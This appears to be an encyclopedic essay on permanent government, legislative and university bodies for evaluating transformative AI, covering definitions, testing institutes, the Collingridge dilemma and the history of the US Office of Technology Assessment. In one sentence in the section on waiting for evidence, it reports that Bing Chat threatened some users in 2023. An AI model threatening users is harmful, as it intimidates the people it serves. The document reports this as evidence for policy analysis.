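# Standing Government Committees and University Programmes for Evaluating Transformative AI

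## What a standing evaluation body is

Standing bodies for evaluating transformative AI are permanent groups of experts who follow and test advanced artificial intelligence and report their findings to policymakers. They sit in governments, parliaments, universities and international organisations. Existing examples include Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre CAISI, and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The rationale is that AI changes faster than most lawmakers can learn about it, so somebody in public service should have the job of keeping up.

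Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term became more common after 2016, when the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky wrote of future AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) explains that the term is attractive because a system could change society this much without matching the human mind. Scholars disagree about how large, broad and lasting a change must be to count, and about how to measure it. The paper proposes three levels: a narrow one for a technology that irreversibly changes a single domain, as nuclear weapons changed war; a middle one for something like electricity; and a "radical" one that corresponds to Karnofsky's meaning.

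Economists tend to define transformative AI by a numerical threshold. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported a definition by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal that requires total-factor productivity (the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain) to grow at least three to five times as fast as it has in the past. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) sets a different and stricter bar, requiring machines that do every economically valuable task better than people.

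The choice matters to a body meant to notice transformative AI when it comes. General-purpose technologies often raise productivity only after firms have reorganised around them, so a body that watched productivity alone would notice late. It could also miss part of the change, because GDP statistics leave out free digital goods and better personalised services (Coyle and Poquiz, cited in Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*).

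A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a developer is a company that trains such models. Which models count as frontier changes as the field advances, but lawmakers need a fixed definition. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as a broadly adaptable model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. This amount of computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. California's legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks too. They also ordered the state's Department of Technology to advise them every year, starting no later than January 2027, on whether the definition still fits.

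### Monitoring, evaluation and assessment

Suppose a developer is about to release a new frontier model called Larch.

Monitoring is the regular collection of data on AI capabilities, use and effects, and it began long before Larch. A small team in a ministry keeps tables of scores on public tests, the computing power behind each new model, the share of firms that use AI, and the number of accidents, and it adds a row for Larch. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build this capacity, and they distinguished monitoring from measurement. Measuring something means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about it, and monitoring means doing so repeatedly so that the results can be compared over time. If 9 per cent of law firms use Larch three months after its release, a regulator learns little from that figure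 alone. If the figure was 2 per cent a month earlier, the regulator can see that use is growing quickly. This work requires no special help from the developer, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to rely on what an ordinary customer could get.

Evaluation means testing a particular AI system to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Here the developer's help usually does matter, because the best time to find a danger in Larch is before the public can use it. Say a testing institute gets this pre-release access, and its staff worry that Larch could help an amateur plan dangerous laboratory work. They run an uplift study, in which 80 volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in task, half with Larch and half with only a web search. Fourteen of the 40 people with Larch finish the task (35 per cent), against six of the 40 without it (15 per cent), so Larch has raised the success rate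 by 20 percentage points. This finding applies only to the task and the version of Larch tested, so the staff have to test again if the developer changes the model.

Repeated evaluation can become monitoring. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of more than a hundred facial recognition systems, showing that they performed unequally across demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark classed this as a periodic audit and argued for producing such results continuously.

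Assessment is an expert summary and judgement of existing evidence, without new tests. Some months after Larch's release, a panel of scientists reads the institute's uplift study, two university papers that found smaller effects, and the ministry's tables. The members argue about whether 80 volunteers are enough and how much a stand-in task can prove. They then advise governments that models of Larch's class probably give amateurs some real help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is an assessment of this kind. It summarises existing research with guidance from more than 100 experts and makes no specific policy recommendations. A panel can catch a weak study by comparing it with others, but if every laboratory has used the same flawed test, the panel's conclusions will have the same flaw.

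People who work in the field use these words interchangeably. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines evaluations as "systematic assessments". It therefore helps to find out whether the staff of a body that claims to evaluate AI ran the tests or read about them.

### Standing and ad hoc bodies

A standing body is an institution with a continuing mandate. An ad hoc body is a commission or task force with one task and an end date. SB 53 grew out of an ad hoc body. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier, much broader bill on frontier models and then convened a working group of experts to propose a policy framework. The group published its final report in June 2025, and SB 53, which became law that September, was an attempt to carry out its recommendations, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. The group was fast and unusually effective for a temporary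 body, but its task ended with the report. SB 53 assigned its yearly duties to permanent offices. The Department of Technology must review the law's definitions, and the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a summary of the serious safety incidents it has reviewed.

Standing bodies come in six main types.

| Type | What it produces | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative committee | Hearings, bill analyses, amendments | Members of the legislature |
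| Advisory committee | Advice from outside experts, usually part-time | The president, minister or agency that appointed them |
| Testing institute | Results of its own staff's evaluations | Ministries and developers, and the public in part |
| Assessment panel | Periodic summaries of the evidence | Governments, often many at once |
| University programme | Research, data series, trained graduates | Researchers, officials, the public |
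| Endowed centre | Research and data series that can outlast any one grant | Researchers, officials, the public |

University programmes and endowed centres do much the same work but are funded differently. An endowed centre runs on the returns from invested capital, while a programme usually has to win its next grant. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's volume came out of a grant-funded research initiative at the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The initiative started with support from the Sloan Foundation and now relies on Sloan and Microsoft.

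Bodies of the same type can have different roles. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) describes four roles for AI governance institutions. A coordinator brings separate efforts into line, as the European Data Protection Board does with national data protection agencies. An analyser draws conclusions from information. Stix's main example is the European Parliament's Think Tank, which writes briefings and studies for members. A policy developer (Stix's term is just "developer") turns such conclusions into proposals that decision-makers are likely to adopt. An investigator checks whether companies or governments obey the rules, much as the European Court of Auditors checks how the EU spends its money.

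Some of these roles conflict. A coordinator serves its members and should have no political agenda, whereas a policy developer has to argue that one measure matters more than another. An investigator must keep its distance from the organisations it investigates while getting complete, current information from them, which Stix called a balancing act. She still expected some institutions to combine roles. She noted that a merged body would spend less time relaying information but might adapt more slowly than a network of small ones.

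In her account, European Commission staff were both analysers and policy developers, since they studied the risks of AI, supported the drafting of ethical guidelines and then wrote the proposal for the EU's AI Act. But their proposal left much of the testing, certification and market surveillance to other institutions. UK AISI is a different kind of hybrid, since its staff test models and also helped run the secretariat for Bengio and colleagues.

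Testing institutes do not fit neatly into any of Stix's four roles. An institute that tests only what companies choose to share is close to an analyser that also runs tests, but it starts to resemble an investigator if its staff have a legal right to demand models and documents. Stix treated this power as a spectrum, from reading public documents to compelling the release of internal ones.

### Two hard cases

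A standing body is defined by its continuing mandate. The U.S. Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) still has one, though it has had no working staff since the 1990s. Congress created OTA through *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* to inform its members about the likely effects of new technologies. OTA's staff produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In 1995 Congress cut off OTA's funding, apart from a sum for an orderly closure, but it never repealed the law, so the office's structure, powers and duties remained in force. In 2019 the House of Representatives voted $6 million to bring the office back, but the final budget contained nothing for it.

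OTA meets the letter of the definition, but it would be silly to call it a standing body when it has no staff to follow developments. The surviving law does have some value, because Congress could reopen the office by appropriating money and reconstituting its oversight board and advisory council, without passing a new founding act. A body that nominally still operates can also lack staff, and its title can make that harder to notice. Wilson (2026) told the House in March 2026 that its AI Center of Excellence, which is meant to help congressional offices use AI, had run without dedicated staff or funding.

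The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has the opposite arrangement. At Congress's direction, it opened a technology assessment office in 2019 and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. That office has been staffed and working for years, but a draft bill to establish it in law, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), appeared only in July 2026. Of the two, the GAO office is plainly the better example of a standing body because it has analysts, even if its legal footing is weaker.

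The other hard case is a continuing series of temporary commissions. Among the committees that have advised American presidents on science, the Congressional Research Service lists a Science Advisory Committee from 1951, a President's Science Advisory Committee from 1956, two more bodies from 1976 and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology from 1990. Each committee needed its own founding decision, although together they resemble one institution with several names. A president who did not want advice could choose not to create the next one.

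Bengio and colleagues' report is harder to classify. It belongs to a series that governments started after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. The series has a chair, a secretariat backed by two permanent institutions, and a subject that carries over from year to year, though not completely. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, so it doesn't track how the evidence on those topics had changed since 2025.

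What decides such cases, I would argue on behalf of the definition, is the morning after publication.

An evaluation body is standing, whatever its founders called it, if it still has staff, last year's data and the authority to begin the next round. The Bletchley series qualifies for as long as its hosts keep paying for the secretariat. The presidential committees qualify only between one founding decision and the next.

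Permanence in this practical sense is one of six things an evaluation body needs. It also needs staff and money, access to models and to the companies' own information, valid and timely measurement, and independence from companies and governments. The sixth is uptake, the use of the body's findings in a law, rule or decision.

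## The argument for permanent bodies and its premises

Advocates of standing evaluation bodies have made their case in pieces, over several years and several papers. Put together, the argument has four premises.

1. Governments know too little about AI to govern it well.
2. The missing knowledge is obtainable.
3. A permanent public body would obtain it better than occasional inquiries or private firms.
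4. Decision-makers will act on what the body finds.

If all four premises are true, governments have a good reason to set up such bodies and keep them running. Evidence could refute any of the four, although "well" and "better" also involve values. Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still want different amounts of safety, speed and public control. The argument also depends on the knowledge being worth its cost, which advocates seldom try to show.

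### Measuring AI as governments measure inflation

Jess Whittlestone, then at a Cambridge research centre, and Jack Clark, then at the developer Anthropic, set out much of this argument in 2021. They pointed out that companies such as Clearview AI had spread facial recognition faster than governments could respond, and that officials were also struggling with deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI), biased software and recommendation systems that drew people towards extremism. Governments usually learned about such things by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow and irregular. Governments monitor the economy more regularly, with statisticians publishing inflation figures on a schedule whether or not anyone is worried about prices that month.

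The proposal was to test AI systems already on the market and to track capabilities that were approaching it. One template for the tests was Gender Shades, a 2018 audit in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis software worked better for some genders and skin types than for others. IBM updated its system in response. Where no suitable test existed, officials could pay for one, such as a set of recordings in different regional accents to check how well speech recognition works for each.

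Tracking new capabilities requires combining several kinds of public data. Counts of research papers show which topics are getting attention. Computer vision, for example, made up 31.7 per cent of AI papers on a leading preprint server in 2020. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, show which fields are advancing. The computing power and data used in new systems can give an even earlier sign. Whittlestone and Clark also suggested combining measures. For example, researchers have made harder versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using cartoons, sculptures and confusing pictures. If scores rise on the ordinary photographs but stall on the harder versions, image recognition is becoming more capable without becoming much more reliable.

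Some fields are harder to assess this way. Robotics laboratories, for example, work under different physical conditions, and their hardware breaks. Amazon held a yearly contest from 2015 to 2017 in which robots picked items off shelves and stowed them, but ended it, apparently because the company was disappointed with the progress. Whittlestone and Clark thought governments might create better tests in such fields themselves.

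They wanted officials to do the central part of the work, but left open whether that meant extra money for an existing team, a new department or something in between. Government would choose the questions and keep the combined datasets, search tools and indexes, while universities and companies could take on contracts that needed deeper expertise, such as reading research papers to judge how important a breakthrough was. Staff inside government would be close to the policymakers who needed the answers, could advise other departments, and could use the same tools on a new question without depending on a supplier.

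They listed six ways governments could use the results. Regulators could check that a system still complied with the rules after an update, which a single test before sale can't establish. Officials could rank products by fairness or energy use, much as Energy Star labels do for appliances. They could help set standard methods for assessing a system's impact, so that companies weren't left to judge their own systems. They could compare their country's research with that of others. They could allocate research money better, since a field with many papers and flat scores probably has a different problem from one with rising scores and few researchers. They could also get early warning of risks and opportunities. If research on AI for cyberattacks suddenly accelerated, for example, a government could spend more on cyber defence.

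The paper also predicted what would happen if governments ignored its proposal. Companies would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy harmful systems. Policymakers would be unpleasantly surprised and legislate in a hurry. Private funders would pay for measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests.

These predictions are hard to assess because governments did part of what the authors asked, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they had done nothing. The forecast of hurried policymaking has some support. Mulani and Whittlestone described the policy response to ChatGPT's launch as "hasty and panicked" in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. But Whittlestone co-wrote both documents, so this is not independent confirmation.

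### Gaps in private monitoring

By 2023 many organisations were already tracking AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, reviewed several of them in *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) and asked what was left for government to do. The government's digital ministry supported the report.

| Tracker in 2023 | Who ran it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Stanford University | Appeared once a year, so parts dated quickly |
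| State of AI Report | Two venture capitalists | Could reflect investors' concerns |
| Database of over 500 AI models | Epoch, a non-profit research group | Missed models whose developers published nothing |
| AI Incident Database | A non-profit collaborative | Favoured failures that made the news |
| AI Watch | European Commission | Concentrated on Europe |

Some trackers relied on volunteers, and others had already closed. More seriously, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish, and companies were publishing less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, its hardware, the computing power used in training and how the company built the dataset. Epoch's staff estimated such details when they were missing.

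A government can get information from AI developers instead of relying on estimates. It can act as a trusted intermediary and promise confidentiality, and if that fails, it can require disclosure by law. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that government could require developers to report computing power and training data in a standard format, and could make cloud companies collect documentation from customers who train models on their machines. Developers of especially risky systems might have a legal duty to disclose more.

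Here the institute went well beyond Whittlestone and Clark, who wanted governments to see only what an ordinary customer could see. The difference affects how strong the third premise is. If public information is enough, a university or a charity could do most of the monitoring, and government's main advantage is that it is less likely to run out of money or interest. If the important facts are private, only a public body can demand them, but it needs legal powers to do so. The institute left open which new powers Britain would need.

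The institute recommended starting at once with small pilots. Britain could keep a national register of AI failures, including incidents known to regulators but not to the public. In a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 96 per cent agreed that leading AI companies should report safety incidents and near misses to the state. Officials could also compile regular figures on computing power from financial reports, import duties and export controls, and ask developers for notice before large training runs. The government had proposed some central monitoring functions in March 2023 but expected to need more than a year to get the first of them working, which the institute thought was too long to wait.

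### The Collingridge dilemma

The usual argument for continuous monitoring goes back to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

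His example was the motor car, which Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could have changed the design and use of cars fairly easily, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but change had become very hard. This happens because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many.

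More study at the start would not have solved the problem. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, many effects of a technology become evident only after people have deployed it, scaled it up and built it into their routines, so legislators learn about them late. Legislators then act slowly because of what *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

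Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He gave up on forecasting and advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover a mistake and then undo the damage, both quickly and at little expense.

Continuous evaluation helps to find faults early, when they are easier to fix. Suppose hospitals begin using Larch, the fictional frontier model, to summarise patients' notes, and it leaves out an allergy in one of every 500 summaries. If evaluators find the fault when ten hospitals use Larch, those hospitals can return to their old procedure within a week. If the fault comes to light five years later, a thousand hospitals may have dismissed their record-keeping staff and bought software that works only with Larch. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues more generally that adaptive governance, in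 which rules change as evidence arrives, works only with up-to-date information about the systems concerned.

Evaluation does much less to reduce the cost of undoing a mistake, the other part of Collingridge's definition. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that readers often reduce his advice to monitoring and searching for errors. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer many small units to a few very large ones, build systems that tolerate error, and make experts less dogmatic. In the hospital example, this might mean a contract that lets each hospital switch to another model. A testing institute could recommend such contracts but not require them.

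Croy raised a harder difficulty, which is that looking for errors is expensive and the right amount to spend depends on how frequent and serious the errors will be. On Collingridge's own account, nobody knows this early in a technology's life. In 1908 people had neither the foresight nor the instruments to monitor air pollution from cars, so they could not have said what monitoring would cost or whether it was worth paying for. Croy responded by rejecting the idea that prediction is impossible. He argued that predictability comes in degrees, and that for most technologies the situation is somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. Forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990, for example, was much easier than forecasting those of the car in 1908.

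AI seems to belong in this middle region. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, training data and computing power, give a rough idea of how future models will perform, but not of what people will do with them. Because this knowledge is partial, Croy's objection is stronger against a large institute than against a small pilot. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a team of three, made up of a policy manager and two specialists. Such a team would be cheap enough to justify even if it found nothing alarming for years. Justifying a budget many times larger would require a better forecast of the harm it might prevent.

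### What sector regulators already know

Some parts of government already know a good deal about AI. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, and its care inspectorate, the CQC, have long dealt with the makers of diagnostic tools. They understand how hospitals evaluate these tools and fit them into treatment, and a central AI team would have little to teach them. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted this and described how regulators can learn about AI in their fields, through means such as inspections, incident reports and complaints. In one of the institute's examples, Sweden's Equality Ombudsman needed no national AI institute to investigate in 2018 how a state-owned bank's algorithm calculated credit risk for people over 60, and the bank changed its rules.

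The institute's reply concerned foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Soon after GPT-4 came out, it was running inside Duolingo's language lessons, Khan Academy's tutor and an assistant for blind people. If such a model tended to give wrong answers confidently, an education regulator would see a bad tutor and a disability regulator would see a dangerous assistant, and neither would have much reason to suspect a common cause. Even if both did, they would send the developer separate and perhaps conflicting demands. A central body could collect the complaints, notice the pattern and send the developer one set of questions.

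This reply is a large concession because it justifies a central team only for dealing with developers and looking for faults that cross sectors. Hospitals, banks and schools would stay with the regulators who know them.

The first premise could also be wrong if officials usually had the information in time but lacked the legal power or political support to use it. Historians of particular failures might find this, and it could be true of some of the surprises that Whittlestone and Clark listed. They pointed out that the technologies had been in development for well over a decade, and that AI researchers tend to publish openly. A government that failed to read published papers was ignorant, but better measurement would have helped only if ignorance was what kept it from acting.

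### Waiting for evidence

Much of the missing knowledge can be obtained, since benchmark scores, research papers and many products are public. The social effects of AI are harder to measure. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that a benchmark score is weak evidence of how a system affects people, and that the score can be misleadingly high if the training data included the test questions. The second premise would fail if evaluators' results were repeatedly unrelated to what happened after release.

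Companies can also make knowledge harder to get. Under Mulani and Whittlestone's pilot, developers would voluntarily report their computing power and test results, ideally at least a month before training a model and again a month before releasing it. They worried that a company might then stop running tests that could reveal something bad. To prevent this, they suggested promises about how officials would use the information, and possibly some protection from liability.

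Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, saw the same incentive in litigation. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the document may later be used against them at trial. They drew the opposite lesson and wanted to make documentation compulsory. This would at least stop a company from keeping silent, though the company can still choose easy tests.

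Casper and colleagues complained mainly about delay. If more evidence can always be obtained, an official can always ask for it before acting. Among their examples from the AI debate was Governor Newsom, who called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when explaining his 2024 veto. Another was Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted no new kinds of regulation until people understood AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues compared such statements with older ones about tobacco. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped to run its campaign of denial, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula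 for inaction and delay".

They added that the available evidence is biased towards reassurance. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Technology companies employ or fund many of the researchers who study AI. Unprecedented dangers also leave no record until they first cause harm. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

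The comparison with tobacco is less persuasive than it looks, because people ask for more evidence whether a danger is real or imaginary, and the famous cases of delay are those where it was real. A fair comparison would also count the scares that came to nothing. Casper and colleagues have a better argument, which doesn't depend on anybody's motives. They distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a labelling rule, because the labels would supply some of the evidence. Their list of 15 process measures begins with government institutes that research risks and evaluate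 AI systems. On this view, a country should found such an institute while the evidence is still thin.

The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, is a main target of the critique. It asked for a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal", and it supported registries, evaluations, incident reports and monitoring. Casper and colleagues complained that it gave regulators no definite role in any of these, and that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to industry. Those ties are a reason to read the article with care, but they do not make its argument wrong. Both groups could support a testing institute, though they would probably disagree over compulsion. Casper and colleagues called the harm from unnecessary registration "practically negligible", which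 may be true, but they did not estimate it.

In California, Newsom's demand for evidence delayed legislation but also led to the working group behind SB 53, a narrower law that the state passed about a year after the veto. Officials who want more evidence should therefore be able to say what evidence would be enough and who will gather it by when, and those who can't are probably stalling. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends avoiding such delays by acting on the best evidence available, stating the uncertainties openly, and revising the rules as monitoring produces more evidence.

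### Licensed private bodies

California's working group also supports the case for temporary inquiries. Whittlestone and Clark allowed that an ad hoc group can be the best choice when very little is known or when a field has just changed rapidly. They added that officials often need continuous data to notice when to convene one. By supplying that data, a permanent body can therefore make temporary ones more useful.

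Relying on companies carries a different risk, which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes as information capture, in which companies gain control over a rule they are subject to by supplying information in such volume and technical detail that regulators cannot keep up. A government with its own analysts has some chance of checking what it receives.

The most developed alternative to a central public body relies on private regulators overseen by the state. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that a legislature create a commission to license private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies and submit to a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort (a civil claim for injury or damage) over harm that other people caused by misusing its models, unless the developer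 had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body neglected its work, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose this protection. Ball meant this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body.

Ball expected such bodies to adapt faster than a government regulator. Several of them could try different methods at once, and some could specialise, for example in models that anyone may download and modify. They could also use AI heavily, whereas government agencies tend to adopt new technology late. Ball was also concerned about funding. He found that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls on AI chips, was short of funds and dependent on outdated computer systems, even though the controls have often had support from both parties. He also feared that every profession threatened by AI would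 lobby a single regulator. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could all press it to hold back products that compete with them.

Some of this applies only to a regulator. An institute that tests models and publishes results cannot ban a product, so lobbyists have less reason to pressure it. The point about money applies just as strongly to an institute. Ball conceded that the British and American institutes had by most accounts recruited able experts, although many people expect hiring to be government's major weakness.

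Ball's plan for private governance would move much of the testing out of government, but it too needs a standing public body. The commission would have to judge whether a private auditor had been negligent, and it could hardly do so without people who can tell good testing from bad. Ball suggested giving a permanent seat to an official such as the director of the US AI Safety Institute. Revoking an auditor's licence would punish careful developers along with careless ones, and if most of the industry used the same auditor, a commission with no independent evidence would find it very hard to take that step.

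The two approaches share an author, Jack Clark. He called for government monitoring in 2021, and in 2023 he and Gillian Hadfield published the paper "Regulatory Markets", which Ball drew on heavily.

The claim that a permanent public body evaluates AI better would be false if licensed private bodies or temporary inquiries spotted dangerous capabilities just as early, at a similar cost, and without being lenient towards the companies that paid them. Ball wanted a test of this kind. Under his proposal, developers who preferred the existing system of liability could stay in it, and lawmakers could eventually compare private bodies by the number of harmful incidents involving the companies they had certified.

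### Monitoring in place of action

A government can also found an institute to avoid doing anything else about AI. When critics ask what it is doing, a minister can point to the institute, which was far easier to create than a legal duty on powerful companies. Findings by Casper and colleagues fit this suspicion. In February 2025 they checked seven jurisdictions against their 15 process measures, and found that Britain and Canada each had an institute but none of the other 14.

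The European Union is a counterexample in the same snapshot. It had an institution of this kind and had fully adopted eight of the other measures, so founding an institute does not prevent a government from legislating. Britain and Canada may have begun with the easiest step. One month's data is not enough to tell whether their institutes were a first step or a substitute.

Whittlestone and Clark anticipated a more innocent version of the problem, in which a measurement body "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government". They advised starting with projects that a particular policymaker had requested, so that someone would be waiting for the results. Bommasani and his co-authors proposed a more ambitious blueprint that matches possible policy responses to different conditions in society. Casper and colleagues found this unworkably vague, but a ministry could make it precise by committing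 in advance to publish a draft rule within 90 days if a model raised amateurs' success rate on a dangerous task by more than an agreed amount. A minister could still break this commitment, but would have to do so publicly.

The fourth premise would be false if governments made the same decisions with a body's findings as without them, even if the findings were good. Experiments on how policymakers use research directly test part of this premise.

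## Committees and what makes them last

Permanence has at least four parts, and a body can have some without the others. A statutory basis is a law that creates the body and fixes its duties, so a minister acting alone cannot abolish it. A recurring budget lets staff plan next year's work without first lobbying for money. Long-serving staff keep the data, methods and contacts when a director or committee chair leaves. Support from more than one party protects the body when its founders lose an election.

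Legislators can provide the statute with a single vote, as they would by passing a bill to put CAISI, the US testing centre, into law. Somebody has to keep supplying the other three parts. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is the clearest test of what a statute can do alone, because it lost everything except its founding law.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

A Democratic Congress and a Republican president created OTA, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment*. Under the founding act, reproduced in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, a Technology Assessment Board set the office's policies and a director carried them out. The board's voting members were six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, so neither party could win a vote without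 help from the other.

OTA studies began with a request from a congressional committee or the board. Staff drew on several disciplines, and experts reviewed their work. The reports covered subjects including biotechnology, Alzheimer's disease and transport. They set out the costs and benefits of possible policies but recommended none, according to *A new office of technology assessment* (2019). This made it easier to serve both parties, since members could use the evidence in a report without accepting someone else's conclusion. But it also made OTA's influence harder to see when the office later had to justify its budget.

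In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had about 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, or $37 million in 2019 prices, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact sheet office of technology assessment*. Congress's other research agencies were larger. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had 3,250 employees and $589 million, and the Congressional Research Service had 543 employees and $125 million. Their work also differed from OTA's. GAO mainly evaluated programmes that were already running, and the Research Service answered legislators' questions quickly. OTA's *The OTA Legacy* describes the office's own analysis as deeper, broader and more technical. OTA had reason to judge itself generously, but a quick answer to a legislator's question would probably not replace a long technical study.

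OTA's early directors disagreed about whom the office should serve. Some critics were disappointed at first because it avoided controversy and acted as an assistant to committees. Russell Peterson, the second director and a former Republican governor of Delaware, wanted it to give early warnings and lead federal technology policy. He published the office's own list of priorities, which ranged from uses of technology in space to its effects on productivity, inflation and employment. This was closer to the original idea of technology assessment, according to the encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment*, but it fitted badly with an office that also existed to help committees. Any body that monitors AI for a legislature will have the same problem, because it has to study dangers that no member has asked about while depending on those members for its money.

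Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections, after promising in their Contract with America to shrink government. The Senate Republican Policy Committee wanted to eliminate the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to save money, and argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of its duties. While the threat was pending, OTA noted that opponents had raised similar concerns in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when Congress was first considering the office. OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

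Closing OTA saved little, since its budget was about 6 per cent of GAO's in 2019 prices. But a party that had promised to cut Congress's staff could close a separate office of 200 people in one budget and point to the result. A cut of the same size inside GAO would have been much less visible. This is an argument for putting a new evaluation team inside a larger agency, although the team would then have to compete with the agency's other work.

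The majority in Congress controlled OTA's budget, so the statute and the evenly divided board gave OTA little protection. By 1995 OTA had lost the majority's support. Its staff, the part of the institution that would take longest to rebuild, then left.

Attempts to revive OTA had to contend with the substitutes Congress had since created. GAO began pilot technology assessments in 2002 and completed 16 by 2019, or about one a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. OTA had produced more than 30 documents a year, although that total includes short background papers. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* describes bills that members proposed in 2003 and 2004 to restore OTA's funding, create a new body, or expand GAO's work. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held hearings on scientific advice in 2006 and December 2019, and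 its *Experts Needed* (2019) records the testimony from the 2019 hearing.

Congress had also commissioned a study of its options from the National Academy of Public Administration. The academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and creating a science adviser's office and a coordinating council. According to the Congressional Research Service, the academy did not evaluate reopening OTA because Congress had been building a replacement at GAO since 2002. Relying on GAO may be sensible if its analysts do the work well, but the study could not establish that they do it better than a reopened OTA would, because it did not compare the two.

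In November 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, again called for Congress to re-establish OTA and keep it independent of the executive branch. He was challenging Chuck Schumer for Senate majority leader. His plan also included a new committee on AI (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

### Committees in Congress

Congress had already tried several temporary arrangements for AI. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, organised nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums, at which senators heard from technology executives and others. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complained that the public and press could not attend and that the Senate released no comprehensive record. They thought the secrecy had helped cause later bills to fail. This is hard to establish, since Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving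 the negotiations and many bills fail after public hearings too. The missing record is a more certain loss, because a senator elected in 2026 cannot check what witnesses predicted in 2023 against what happened.

The House of Representatives set up a bipartisan AI task force, which heard from experts, published a report and expired. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called the report non-committal and incomplete but still urged Congress to make the task force permanent, arguing that members and staff had learned a good deal that would otherwise be lost. In November 2026 three House Democrats launched an AI Safety and Innovation caucus, but a caucus is an informal group of members with no power to compel testimony or advance a bill.

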